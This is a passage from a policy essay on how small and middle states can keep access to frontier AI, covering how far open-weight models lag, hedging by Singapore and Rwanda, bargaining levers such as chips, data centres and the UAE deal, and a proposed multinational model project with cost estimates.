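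Hass (2025) gives Southeast Asian governments similar advice. He thinks being caught between the United States and China is uncomfortable, but safer than being seen as belonging to one of them. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts more emphasis on countries acting together. It argues that no middle power can match the United States or China on its own, but that middle powers can preserve some choice as a group.

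### Ding's history of earlier technologies

In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from history that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, mainly benefit the country where they spread most widely. He argues that they raise productivity in a great many industries, but each industry has to reorganise before it benefits, so the gains take decades to arrive. Many other accounts of economic rivalry credit the country that invents a technology and dominates the new industries around it.

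Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. In the first, France had excellent scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could build and adapt iron machinery. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the new chemical industry, yet the United States became the leading economy as machine tools and interchangeable parts spread through its factories. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and some semiconductors, but American industries adopted computers more widely, and Japan never overtook the United States. Ding argues that the winner in each case succeeded because it trained many ordinary engineers.

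However, these were great powers competing for economic leadership, while a small state mainly wants to stay able to refuse demands. AI could make it richer but easier to coerce. Adopters of earlier technologies also ended up with the machines and with people who understood them. Britain banned skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843, but the knowledge got out anyway. American mill owners could then keep their looms running without British permission, whereas a ministry that uses a hosted model always depends on its supplier's permission.

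Latecomers may also have less time than they had with electricity. Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) warn in *The AI Divide* that competition between the United States and China could leave most countries behind. Ding's history therefore best supports the adoption view for states that can hold the technology themselves, which for most means using open-weight models.

### How far open-weight models trail

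The harm a cut-off would do to a state that has planned ahead depends on how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, measured how many days leading open-weight models lag behind closed ones. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a news summary in Japanese, explains his method. Raschka used one fixed version of an index of benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, because the firm often changes the tests. For each leading open-weight model, he looked back from the day its weights came out for a publicly available closed model that had already scored at least as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. Most other leading open models were two to six months behind when they came out.

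Measuring the lag on release day makes open models look better than they are, because the lag grows every day until the next open model appears. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model and was 93 days behind.

Other methods give slightly longer lags. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months since January, using an index of many benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI. The gap in ability was about the same as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, used the length of the tasks that models can complete to estimate a lag of 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

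Even these figures may overstate how good open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post covering 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers can train for a public test, on purpose or by accident, so private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will handle a ministry's own files.

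Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, by Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry (October 2026), uses a version of Epoch's index that covers only cyber skills. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2. On 70 short exercises in skills such as reverse engineering, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer such simulations. It also warns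 that neither result shows whether open models will repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview made in April.

### Whether the lag will stay short

Open models keep up partly through distillation. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This costs much less than working out independently how to produce such answers. But it requires access to the stronger model, so American developers could slow it by blocking suspicious accounts or not releasing their best systems.

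Researchers disagree about how much stopping distillation would achieve. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged that distillation from Claude was clearly part of Kimi K3's success but nowhere near all of it. The model was also the largest open one so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the attention to distillation has distracted people from the market for training material. Leading American labs pay enormous sums for new practice tasks, which trailing labs later buy at a steep discount. If Lambert is right, stopping distillation would lengthen the trailing labs' lag but not make it grow indefinitely.

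I would worry more about whether developers keep publishing.

The greater uncertainty is commercial and political. Meta became the best-known American publisher of open weights through its Llama models, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, as available only through hosted access. Developers also lose sales when they publish weights, because any cloud company can then offer the same model. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* gives the example of a DeepSeek model that cost $0.28 per million tokens (the fragments of text by which developers bill) from DeepSeek and $0.18 from the cheapest other host.

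Safety concerns may also make developers more cautious. In August Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by about two weeks to finish security checks, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. It planned to offer the most sensitive cyber functions only to verified users, whom Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes as selected security partners working in controlled environments. Z.ai's co-founder Jie Tang wants the most advanced capabilities to be as open as possible, but under China's draft export controls the decision may not be his. A state that relies on open weights therefore still needs a few companies, most of them Chinese, to publish the next model.

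### What Singapore would keep after a cut-off

Singapore's National AI Strategy 2.0, published in December 2023, focuses on skills and uses. It aims to roughly triple the number of AI practitioners, to 15,000. The Business Times' *Small states, big choices* says the thinking behind Singapore's approach is that agency matters more than ownership.

Singapore buys frontier AI from abroad and works hard to attract the companies that sell it. More than 40 AI companies opened or announced offices there in 2026, according to The Business Times' *Singapore courts AI firms in edge over its rival Hong Kong*. Almost half are American, about a fifth are European, and a much smaller share are Chinese. The Economic Development Board gives each new company an account manager, who arranges meetings with banks and regulators. Senior defence officials visited the French developer Mistral in 2023, when its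 Paris office was about twice the size of a hotel room.

These offices would not keep a hosted model running if the US government ordered its developer to stop. Five of the first 12 jobs that Anthropic advertised in Singapore were in sales. Mistral is more useful as a backup, because a US order to American developers would not automatically bind a French one.

Hong Kong gives some idea of what a rich hub loses without the leading American models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer ChatGPT or Claude there, and in April 2026 Goldman Sachs cut its Hong Kong staff off from Anthropic's models. A trader at a global bank said that AI had helped his team develop and test ideas faster, and that they now feared falling behind competitors who still had Claude. This is one anonymous account, and nobody has measured the effect on the city. But it suggests that firms first work more slowly, and that business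 may then move to a rival hub.

Some of what Singapore builds would survive. Its best-known model, Sea-Lion, specialises in Southeast Asian languages. Recent versions are open-weight models from foreign developers, including Google and Alibaba, with further training for the region. Singapore could keep using its copies, but a better Sea-Lion would depend on someone publishing a better base model. New chips to run it would need an American licence under the November rule.

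Singapore's testing and regulation would survive best. In 2022 the country launched AI Verify, a set of tools for testing AI systems, and it has an AI safety institute. Its testers could no longer examine the withdrawn models, but they would be more useful because ministries and banks would need to know which replacements were reliable. Singapore has no general AI law and relies on voluntary guidelines and on existing rules for areas such as finance and personal data. No foreign supplier can withdraw those rules, and regulators could use them now to make banks show that they can switch models.

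### What a poor state could copy

Leicht and Ball do not apply their argument to the least developed states, which they think lack the institutions that AI would transform. Rwanda could not copy Singapore's 40 new offices. But parts of the approach are cheap, and open-weight models make them cheaper. In Artificial Analysis's tests, a task costs an average of $0.04 with DeepSeek's most capable model and $2.75 with Fable.

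Rwanda could do this without its own data centre by renting an open-weight model from a cloud company. If that company dropped it, Rwanda could run the same weights with another. This is safer than depending on one developer, although many large hosts answer to the same few governments. Rwanda could also keep a smaller model on its own machine for emergencies. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier.

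In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. These models might be good enough for translation or reading forms, but probably not for complicated work. The other precautions mainly require attention. Rwanda could keep its records in formats that any model can use, keep some staff who can work without AI, and have a small team check how models perform in Kinyarwanda.

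### Where a few months matter

Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop, distinguishes uses that need frontier AI from those for which "good enough" AI will do, and finds that governments often have not worked out which are which. Most public services probably need only "good enough" AI. If a clinic loses Fable 5.2 and switches to Kimi K3.1 Pro, it has roughly what the best-equipped clinics had three months earlier, and its patients' needs are the same. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects open models to spread in repetitive automation, which would include much of a government's paperwork.

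Cyber defence is different because the attackers' tools improve too. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into AISI's hardened network, but GPT-6.2 Astra, released about five months later, always did. Five months is less than Epoch's estimate of how far open-weight models lag in cybersecurity. A ministry defending itself with open models could therefore face a foreign intelligence service whose attacks the ministry's tools could not reproduce. Mowshowitz makes the related point that open models are fewer months behind than they were, but each month now brings more improvement.

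Open models also help attackers directly. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In August, the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

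Open models seem closest to the frontier in the skill that defenders need most, which is finding and confirming software flaws. Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of this skill, slightly above the 83.8% it reported for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5. That gap matters to defenders too, because few ministries can fix everything at once and they need to know which flaws an attacker can actually exploit.

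Chips are a harder problem for the fallback. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up for running it uses at least 64 AI chips, which almost every state has to import. Mozilla, quoted by Tom's Hardware, describes such a model as "open but not runnable by most who hold it".

Taiwan makes the chips, but the best open models come from China. In 2025 it barred government departments from using DeepSeek. If it also refused to run other Chinese models on its own machines, it might turn to Amazon's Ergo, which was 175 days behind the best closed models when it was released.

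Supporters of adoption have two convincing answers. Owning a model would solve neither problem. A small state's own model would need the same imported chips and would probably trail the open models it could download for free. Avoiding AI would not stop the attacks either, and would leave the state with fewer people able to respond to them.

Supporters of this view also recommend treating the most sensitive uses separately. Chatham House recommends that states build real independence in defence and essential infrastructure and accept dependence elsewhere. But a small state cannot build a frontier model for cyber defence, so it has to secure access to someone else's. According to the Stanford memo, American promises of access are unlikely to carry much weight unless each side has something the other needs. The memo suggests that India could offer data and Brazil energy, but it does not identify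 what a state without such assets could offer.

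## The view that small states must bargain for access

A state that needs someone else's frontier models has to give the supplier a reason to keep serving it. Anton Leicht and Tom Davidson, who writes for Forethought, a research group that studies how very advanced AI could change the world, both doubt that goodwill or a signed contract is reason enough. In their view, access lasts only while withdrawing it would do the supplier more harm than good. In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* (2025), Leicht wrote that if the superpowers locked up their best models, middle powers could keep access only by embedding themselves so deeply in one superpower's supply chains or alliances that cutting them off "would be prohibitively costly".

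### The bargaining inequality

As a formula, the claim is that access lasts while

L > G

where L is everything the supplier would lose by cutting the state off, and G is everything it would gain.

| Term | Side | How it may change as AI advances |
|---|---|---|
| Income from the state's users, less what other buyers would pay for the same compute | L | Small while compute is scarce, larger if it becomes plentiful |
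| Chips, machines or goods that the state could withhold | L | Grows with demand for them, shrinks if AI helps the supplier make its own |
| The supplier's data centres on the state's soil | L | Grows as companies build more, shrinks once they have enough at home |
| Diplomatic and military help | L | Grows in a close race with China, shrinks if one side pulls far ahead |
| What the rival power gains if the state changes sides | L | The same |
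| Compute freed for other uses | G | Grows while compute is scarce |
| Less misuse, theft and copying of models | G | Grows as models become more dangerous, shrinks if defences improve |
| Concessions that a threat could win | G | Grows as the state relies more on AI |
| A longer lead over the state's firms and forces | G | Grows if small leads compound |

Access depends on both the company that sells the model and its government, which can forbid the sale. If a sale is blocked, the company loses the income, while the government receives any concessions the buying country makes. A country can therefore be a valued customer of Anthropic and still lose access because it matters little to the Commerce Department. Much of Leicht's advice is about getting companies with money at stake to lobby their own governments.

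Davidson expects every country except the leader to lose bargaining power. He thinks American companies will probably build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks), and that the United States might then produce around 99% of world output. A country in that position would need few allies. The United States still needs help because it is unclear whether it or China will build superintelligence first, so Davidson wants other states to bargain now.

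He also argues, more hopefully, that AI creates value in combination with factories, workers, know-how and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If AI companies compete on price and capture only a small part of that value, other countries could stay rich simply by having access. This would help Germany more than Rwanda, which has fewer factories for AI to improve.

A state that is safe from a complete cut-off can still face smaller pressures. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht separates three risks: the supplier may overcharge, restrict supply, or cut it off. A cut-off would ruin the supplier's reputation with every other customer, but a price rise or slower service would do the supplier very little harm. For the first two risks, he recommends much the same hedging as Chatham House, with software that can switch between models and suppliers in several countries. To withstand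 a cut-off, a state needs its own secure data centres for sensitive work and a weaker model from a dependable ally to fall back on.

### Chokepoints in the chip supply chain

A state that controls a step in chip production can offer continued supply in return for access to frontier AI. Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, names the lithography machines of the Dutch company ASML, South Korea's high-bandwidth memory and Taiwan's chips. He thinks the countries that make these products can invest more in what they already do well if AI developers continue to need them. In July, the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge announced a project that starts from the similar idea that a place in the AI supply chain can give a country far more leverage than its diplomatic weight suggests.

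No government has openly traded a chokepoint for access to frontier models. The Netherlands has mostly used its control over ASML's exports on Washington's behalf, to keep the most advanced machines out of China. Chatham House suggests a quieter trade, in which a state finds one or two niches where it is already strong, blocks foreign takeovers of the firms in them, and offers those firms' skills to AI companies in exchange for guaranteed long-term access.

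A state that threatens to withhold supplies risks retaliation on other matters. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Leicht gave tariffs and intelligence sharing, including over Ukraine, as examples, and said that no clever AI policy could prevent such retaliation. Taiwan has the most valuable product to withhold, but it would be threatening the United States, which supplies most of its weapons.

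Chokepoints also lose their value over time. Leicht accepts that other producers may start making the same equipment or that it may become obsolete, and AI that speeds up engineering could make this happen sooner. He thinks chokepoints give their owners time and money to find the next thing AI developers will need.

### Data centres in return for access

In *Cut Off*, Leicht considers hosting data centres the most widely available bargaining tool. American developers are short of compute, and the United States has limited sites, gas turbines and public tolerance for data centres. Leicht proposes that other countries offer cheap or guaranteed electricity in return for a promise from the developer or cloud company always to provide frontier models there. If the company breaks the promise, the host turns off the power and the company is left with an expensive building it cannot use. The company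 therefore has a strong reason to fight any US government order to break the promise.

Leicht would ask that any model on sale in the United States also be on sale in the host country. To be attractive, the host has to build quickly. His benchmark for building a big data centre is 18 to 24 months, and he thinks a country that could complete a gigawatt of capacity in one to two years would have a good basis for a deal.

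As of June, Leicht knew of no deal that included such a guarantee. He said Norway's Stargate project had the beginnings of one, but the parties negotiated it before access became an urgent concern, and OpenAI later gave up part of the project to Microsoft. Britain tried an agreement with the US government, the Technology Prosperity Deal. In December 2025, American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks. OpenAI later backed out of its British data-centre plans, citing copyright rules and energy prices. Leicht concludes that states should deal with companies directly, because a government can reopen a deal over any unrelated dispute.

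Parity has a large gap. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the Fable 5 shutdown did not violate parity, since Americans lost the model too. But they lost it only because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. A developer that learns to do this could obey the next such order without cutting off Americans. It would then have much less reason to oppose the order, apart from its investments abroad.

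Leicht does not expect data centres alone to secure access to restricted models such as Mythos 5. He thinks a state also has to meet American security standards, which will inevitably include questions about its firms' ties to China.

### What the UAE gave and received

The United Arab Emirates has made the largest deal of this type. In May 2025 it and the United States announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with five gigawatts of data centres, which the Emirati company G42 would build. Several sources give parts of the terms:

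- American companies operate the data centres, and the compute is for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, according to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).
- The UAE invests in, builds or finances data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own. It also brings its national security rules closer to America's, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025).
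- The UAE cuts its AI ties with China, as Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports.
- In return it can import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, of which G42 keeps a fifth, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*.

The UAE got chips but, as far as Leicht knows, no promise of access to models. He thinks it was in no position to ask for much more, because selling it chips was already controversial in Washington. Its status later improved. It joined Pax Silica in January 2026, and the Commerce Department eased export controls on it in July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)*. The Jerusalem Post reports that G42 could then buy chips freely for at least nine months. That is a short guarantee, given that the country's first cluster alone costs $30 billion.

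The UAE also gave up its freedom to seek other partners in return for access. It had tried to balance the United States, its old ally, against China, its largest trading partner, and KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* notes that this had limited its supply of American chips under President Biden. By May 2026, its ambassador in Washington was telling an audience, "We are not hedging," according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). With this statement, the UAE reassures Washington about smuggling but also signals that it has no alternative to the United States.

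Hosting also made the country a target. After the Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres in March, Iran's armed forces named the new campus in a video. Reuters' sources said in September that the authorities would probably spread the project over several sites and were considering air defences and underground halls. In October, everything beyond the first gigawatt was still only planned, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

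In principle the UAE could now carry out the threat Leicht describes and turn off the electricity. But it would be very reluctant to do so, because it hosts American forces and Iran recently bombed it for hosting them. The deal probably protects the UAE against a company that wants to leave, because the company would lose money, but it offers much less protection against the US government.

Other rich hubs may not be able to copy it. Singapore's data centres already use about 7% of its electricity, and Khaleej Times' *How UAE is building AI power through infrastructure, talent* (2026) reports that scarce land and a hot climate have made the Singaporean government selective about new data centres.

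### Custom and shares

A simpler approach is to be a good customer. Davidson argues that the more a country uses frontier AI, the more an AI company would lose by leaving, and that a bigger market also means higher prices. Leicht thinks this leverage is much weaker than it was for ordinary software. Microsoft can sell another copy of a program at almost no cost, whereas every answer from a frontier model uses chips that could serve someone else. If a country pays a developer $100 million a year and other buyers would pay $95 million for the same compute, the developer loses only $5 million by leaving. Washington may also decide that American firms should be served first.

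By Hirschman's logic, heavy use also makes a small state easier to threaten, because it increases what the state would lose if cut off far more than it increases the developer's income.

Davidson also suggests that states buy shares in the leading AI companies once these go public, in return for guarantees of access. Gulf states have come closest to trying this. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the region's state funds are financing American AI infrastructure. On 2 November the Emirati oil company ADNOC and G42 announced a partnership with OpenAI, and Abu Dhabi investment firms signed agreements with OpenAI covering the use of AI in public administration. These contracts for services may be valuable, but investment has not visibly secured a right to future models.

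An ordinary shareholder has no claim on a company's products, and even a written guarantee of access would not bind the US government, which could also freeze the shares. But a state that loses wages and tax revenue to foreign AI companies would get some of the money back as dividends if it owned shares in them. Shares are therefore a sensible purchase for Norway or Singapore, though they help with budgets more than with access.

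### Political support and the theory of shelter

States without chips or capital can offer loyalty. Davidson argues that states which support American aims diplomatically and militarily give the United States a reason to keep them strong. Leicht adds that a country hosting important military bases might get a stable deal without building data centres.

Scholars of small states have long studied this trade. The Icelandic political scientist Baldur Thorhallsson calls it shelter. In his theory, small states are so exposed that they need a larger state or an international organisation to reduce their risks before a crisis, absorb the shock during it, and help them recover. Shelter can be political, economic or societal. Societal shelter means access to other countries' education, ideas and technology. The small state gives up some of its autonomy in return. Thorhallsson thinks it may still be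 better off, because a state without shelter has little real freedom in a crisis.

His own country shows how such an arrangement can end. During the Cold War, Iceland hosted an American base that NATO badly wanted. Iceland threatened to close the base during its fishing disputes with Britain, and in 1976 Britain gave way. The United States closed the base in 2006, when it saw little further need for it. When Iceland's banks collapsed two years later, the US Federal Reserve offered dollars to the central banks of Denmark, Norway and Sweden but turned Iceland down. The United States had come to need Iceland less, though Iceland was no less loyal, and AI could reduce its need for many allies at once.

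In Thorhallsson's theory, an organisation can also provide shelter. Iceland eventually got loans from the International Monetary Fund and its Nordic neighbours. A small member of the European Union might likewise do better to work for a European access deal than to seek its own in Washington, provided the larger members include it.

### Turning to China and standing in the middle

Davidson thinks this bargaining requires a credible alternative, and that China is the only one for frontier AI. He says allies should be ready to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead if the United States refuses to give them enough access for their security. He admits that this is far outside what politicians now consider acceptable. He also proposes giving allies a way to disable American data centres if the United States breaks a deal, and building AI that refuses to crush other states.

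Nobody has yet made Davidson's threat over chips, and only a few countries could. Rwanda could move its ministries to Chinese models, since the best of them is only about three months behind, but Washington would lose so little that threatening to do so would give Rwanda hardly any leverage.

When a state that matters to the United States deals with China, it increases both what the United States would lose by driving it away and what the United States would gain by cutting it off, since every Chinese customer or partner is another route by which chips and models might leak. In the UAE's case, the gain from cutting it off increased more. China may be no more dependable than the United States, as its draft export controls suggest.

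Some writers believe that a state can gain influence from its position between rival powers. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* argues that India, France and Japan could build AI together and then threaten to switch to open-weight models or to processors based on RISC-V, an open chip design. The Atlas Institute (2025) describes Singapore, where Google and Meta run research centres alongside Alibaba and Huawei, as a broker, but warns that other countries cannot copy its approach in full.

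A state acting as a broker does well as long as both sides want a meeting place and neither minds who else is there. Leicht's 2025 essay argues that states in the middle can shop around if the great powers treat AI like oil and mainly want to sell it, but have to pick a patron if the powers treat it like a weapon. American policy moved towards treating AI like a weapon in 2026, and in November Singapore's Chinese customers were one reason Washington restricted its chips. Singapore still has influence as a place to do business, but could not use it to stop the restriction.

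### Caffarra's charge of vassalage

The economist Cristina Caffarra rejects the whole approach. In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, Caffarra (2026) criticizes a later proposal by Leicht, in which European manufacturers would combine their factories and data with American models and share the profits. She argues that this would shift Europe's dependence from cloud computing to manufacturing.

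In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, Caffarra (2026) writes that profits go to the side with more bargaining power, which depends on having other options. A manufacturer has several options before it signs a deal, but none once a model runs through its machines, prices, correspondence and trade secrets, and no contract can foresee everything that will change over the years. Caffarra points out that Europeans heard the same promise of leverage about app stores, which needed apps just as apps needed them, but there were two app stores and two million apps.

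Leicht had answered much of Caffarra's argument before she made it. *Beware the Permanent Periphery* openly accepts "deeply entrenched technological dependence" and even geopolitical submission in exchange for access. He thinks refusing would leave a country worse off, because protecting its own weaker AI makes its firms less competitive, so it has to protect them too, and then the firms that buy from them. The country stays comfortable for a while but ends up with nothing the leading countries want. His advice on software that can switch between models is also meant to preserve the options Caffarra expects to disappear.

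The disagreement depends heavily on how good the alternatives are. Caffarra notes that open-weight models have narrowed the gap, and a factory that can switch to one at tolerable cost keeps some bargaining power after it signs. If the gap widens, her warning about dependence becomes more serious, but so does Leicht's warning about refusing. I think she is right that leverage at signing is a poor guide to leverage five years later, and the UAE's experience supports her. Her remedy, a European system built from the chips up, is feasible for a continent but not for a small state outside the EU, which can still take her advice about keeping an exit.

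### States with little to offer

Leicht says low-income countries have very little leverage. A one-gigawatt data centre would need roughly twice the power that all of Rwanda's power stations can produce. Rwanda also has no company like ASML and no large state fund, so L is close to zero for such a country.

G is usually close to zero too. Rwanda uses little compute, and nobody gains much by singling it out. It is more likely to lose access by accident, through a rule that officials wrote with other countries in mind. The diffusion rule, for example, put China and the Central African Republic in the same tier, and no American company had enough business in the latter to object.

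A poor state can do more about G than about L. It can secure its government networks, check who buys chips, and agree to reasonable tests of who may use the most dangerous models, so that officials in Washington have no particular reason to exclude it. This is cheaper than building a gigawatt of capacity, but it means adopting rules from abroad. It also may not be enough, since Singapore was put on the November list even though it already had good controls.

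Bargaining in groups works best for states that each have something to add. According to guywj in *The Future's Not Set*, Judith Dada proposed in The Economist after the Fable shutdown that middle powers pool Dutch lithography, Korean memory, Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British security expertise. It would be harder to retaliate against all of them than against one. Brookings suggests a more practical start, with binding agreements to buy one another's AI products in areas such as health care and transport.

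Each member of a coalition can do better by leaving it. Les Rencontres Économiques' *Power in the Twenty-First Century* observes that Washington has more leverage when it presses countries one at a time. Leicht expects Britain, South Korea and Japan to prefer their own arrangements with the United States, and these countries include some of the members a coalition would need most.

A supplier could still fairly easily ignore a group made up only of poor small states. Its members could get lower prices, share lawyers and testers, and write one contract that lets all of them change supplier, but joint buying would not put them ahead of richer customers in a shortage. COVAX, through which many poorer countries obtained vaccines during the Covid pandemic, fell far behind its targets in 2021 after India, its main early supplier, held back exports to vaccinate its own people. To do better with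 AI, these states would need a partner with leverage, such as the EU or a coalition like Dada's, to write their access into its own deal. In return, they could mainly offer their votes in international bodies.

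## The view that smaller states should own frontier AI jointly

Even under a good access deal, someone else owns the model. Some researchers therefore want states to own frontier AI themselves. No small state could pay for that alone, and probably no middle power could either, so every proposal involves joint ownership. Researchers disagree mainly about the role of the United States. Some would exclude it because the aim is to stop depending on it, while others would let it lead because it has most of the compute and the best developers.

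### A project without the United States

Leicht would rather bargain for access, but *The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026) sets out a plan in case bargaining fails. The plan assumes that the best systems are so much better than the rest that their owners gain a large economic and military advantage, and that the US government is too erratic for any deal or economic interest to restrain it. If both are true, a state without its own frontier system is at the mercy of those that have one. Leicht wrote this within days of the June 2026 directive. He was alarmed less by any hostility towards allies than by how little the US government had thought about them.

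*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "frontier premium" for the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. A state would gain most from having its own model when progress is fast and the premium is large, because Washington then has the most reason to restrict access. Even in that case, Winter-Levy and his Carnegie colleagues think some middle powers would do better to find a chokepoint than to own a model.

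Leicht's coalition would begin with the EU, Canada and Australia. Europe has the industry and the tax base, but no frontier developer and too little compute. Canada has researchers, and both Canada and Australia have room for data centres. Leicht would invite Britain, Japan and South Korea but does not count on them, because they need American protection. He would offer cooperation to smaller countries such as Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand.

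### The bill for a small member

Leicht told Tom Reed (2026) in the June interview for 80,000 Hours that the project would cost about $500 billion over four years. He called this an educated guess and expected every six months of delay to add about $100 billion. Nearly six months have passed, so by his estimate the cost is now close to $600 billion.

The burden depends on who joins. In rounded figures for 2025, the EU, Canada and Australia have a combined GDP of about $25 trillion, and Britain, Japan and South Korea would add about $10 trillion. Estonia, with 1.4 million people and a GDP of roughly $46 billion, can stand for a small member. If everyone paid in proportion to GDP, the yearly cost would be:

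| | EU, Canada and Australia | The same, with Britain, Japan and South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP, if the project costs $500 billion | 0.50% | 0.36% |
| Share of GDP, if it costs $600 billion | 0.60% | 0.43% |
| Estonia's bill, if it costs $500 billion | $230 million | $165 million |
| Estonia's bill, if it costs $600 billion | $275 million | $195 million |

EU members already pay around 1% of national income into the EU's budget. Another half a percent would be a large increase, but they could afford it. Leicht agrees that the sum is not absurd for rich democracies but doubts that any finance ministry would pay its share, because governments would be borrowing for a speculative venture with no obvious customers. Even rich companies struggle just behind the frontier. Elon Musk's xAI, for instance, now rents computing power to Anthropic.

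The estimate may also be too low. Brookings expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, more than Leicht's coalition would spend in four years. The comparison is a little unfair, since those companies supply several competing developers and serve customers worldwide. But a coalition that wanted its hospitals and tax offices to use the model would also have to pay for the compute to run it.

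### Pressure and defection

Europe has faced a mild version of the American pressure that Leicht expects. In 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers to object to Galileo, Europe's planned alternative to the American GPS satellites. Europe built Galileo anyway, but in 2004 it agreed to change a planned signal so that American forces could jam it without jamming their own. An AI coalition might reach a similar compromise by accepting American conditions on what its model could do. It would be in a weaker position than Europe was with Galileo, because Europe had its own rockets but has no substitute for Nvidia's chips.

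Washington could also offer a member incentives to leave. Leicht imagines it offering Britain large data centres and a broad exemption from export controls. The remaining members could bear the loss of one country's money. If Canada left the core group, the others' share would rise from 0.50% to 0.55% of GDP. If Germany left, it would rise to about 0.63%, and Estonia would pay a total of $290 million a year. A worse problem is that the country that left would get American models at once, while the others would still be paying for a model that does not exist yet.

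To keep members from leaving, Leicht wants them to commit most of the money, staff and infrastructure in advance. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University points out that members of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, by contrast decided on each new accelerator separately, so they could build trust without risking everything at the start. Estonia would find it much easier to join on those terms, but every funding decision would give Washington another chance to split the coalition.

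guywj suggests trying Dada's plan to pool chokepoints first, as a cheaper test of the coalition. If the coalition broke up, its members would have learned that it could not hold without spending $500 billion to find out, and if it held but the bargaining failed, they could use the same organisation to build a model.

### Chips, tools and time

Leicht guesses that the project would need roughly 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips or their equivalent, six times what the United Arab Emirates may import in a year under its deal with Washington. The EU plans to invest €20 billion in "AI gigafactories" with up to 100,000 advanced chips each, and the project would need as many chips as thirty of them.

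Nvidia would probably like another large customer, but as Leicht says, a US government that restricted Fable 5 has little reason to export the chips for a European equivalent that it could not control. The coalition could threaten to withhold ASML's machines in return, but guywj notes that the Dutch monopoly has so far brought more American pressure and almost no leverage.

The engineers would also need AI to write their code. In June the best coding agents were American, and Leicht thought the project would have to secure access to them until it could build its own. Open-weight models are now so close behind the American agents that the project could probably start with them. But if open models stay that close, Leicht's first premise looks weak, and members could save most of the $500 billion by using them.

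Enough researchers exist to staff a joint project. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, from the Oxford Martin School, reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left home for American laboratories, and the project would have to persuade them to come back.

The time a joint project would take is a harder problem. European states did break an American monopoly by pooling their efforts in Airbus, as Hindustan Times points out, but Airbus was founded in 1970 and first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003. An AI model released a year late may already be worse than a free one, whereas a late airliner can still sell well for decades.

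Until the coalition's model was ready, its members would still use American models while openly building a rival to them. For a small member, this would be the most dangerous period. Estonia, for example, would face any American retaliation along with the other members, and if the project failed, Estonia would have lost the goodwill it might have needed for a separate deal.

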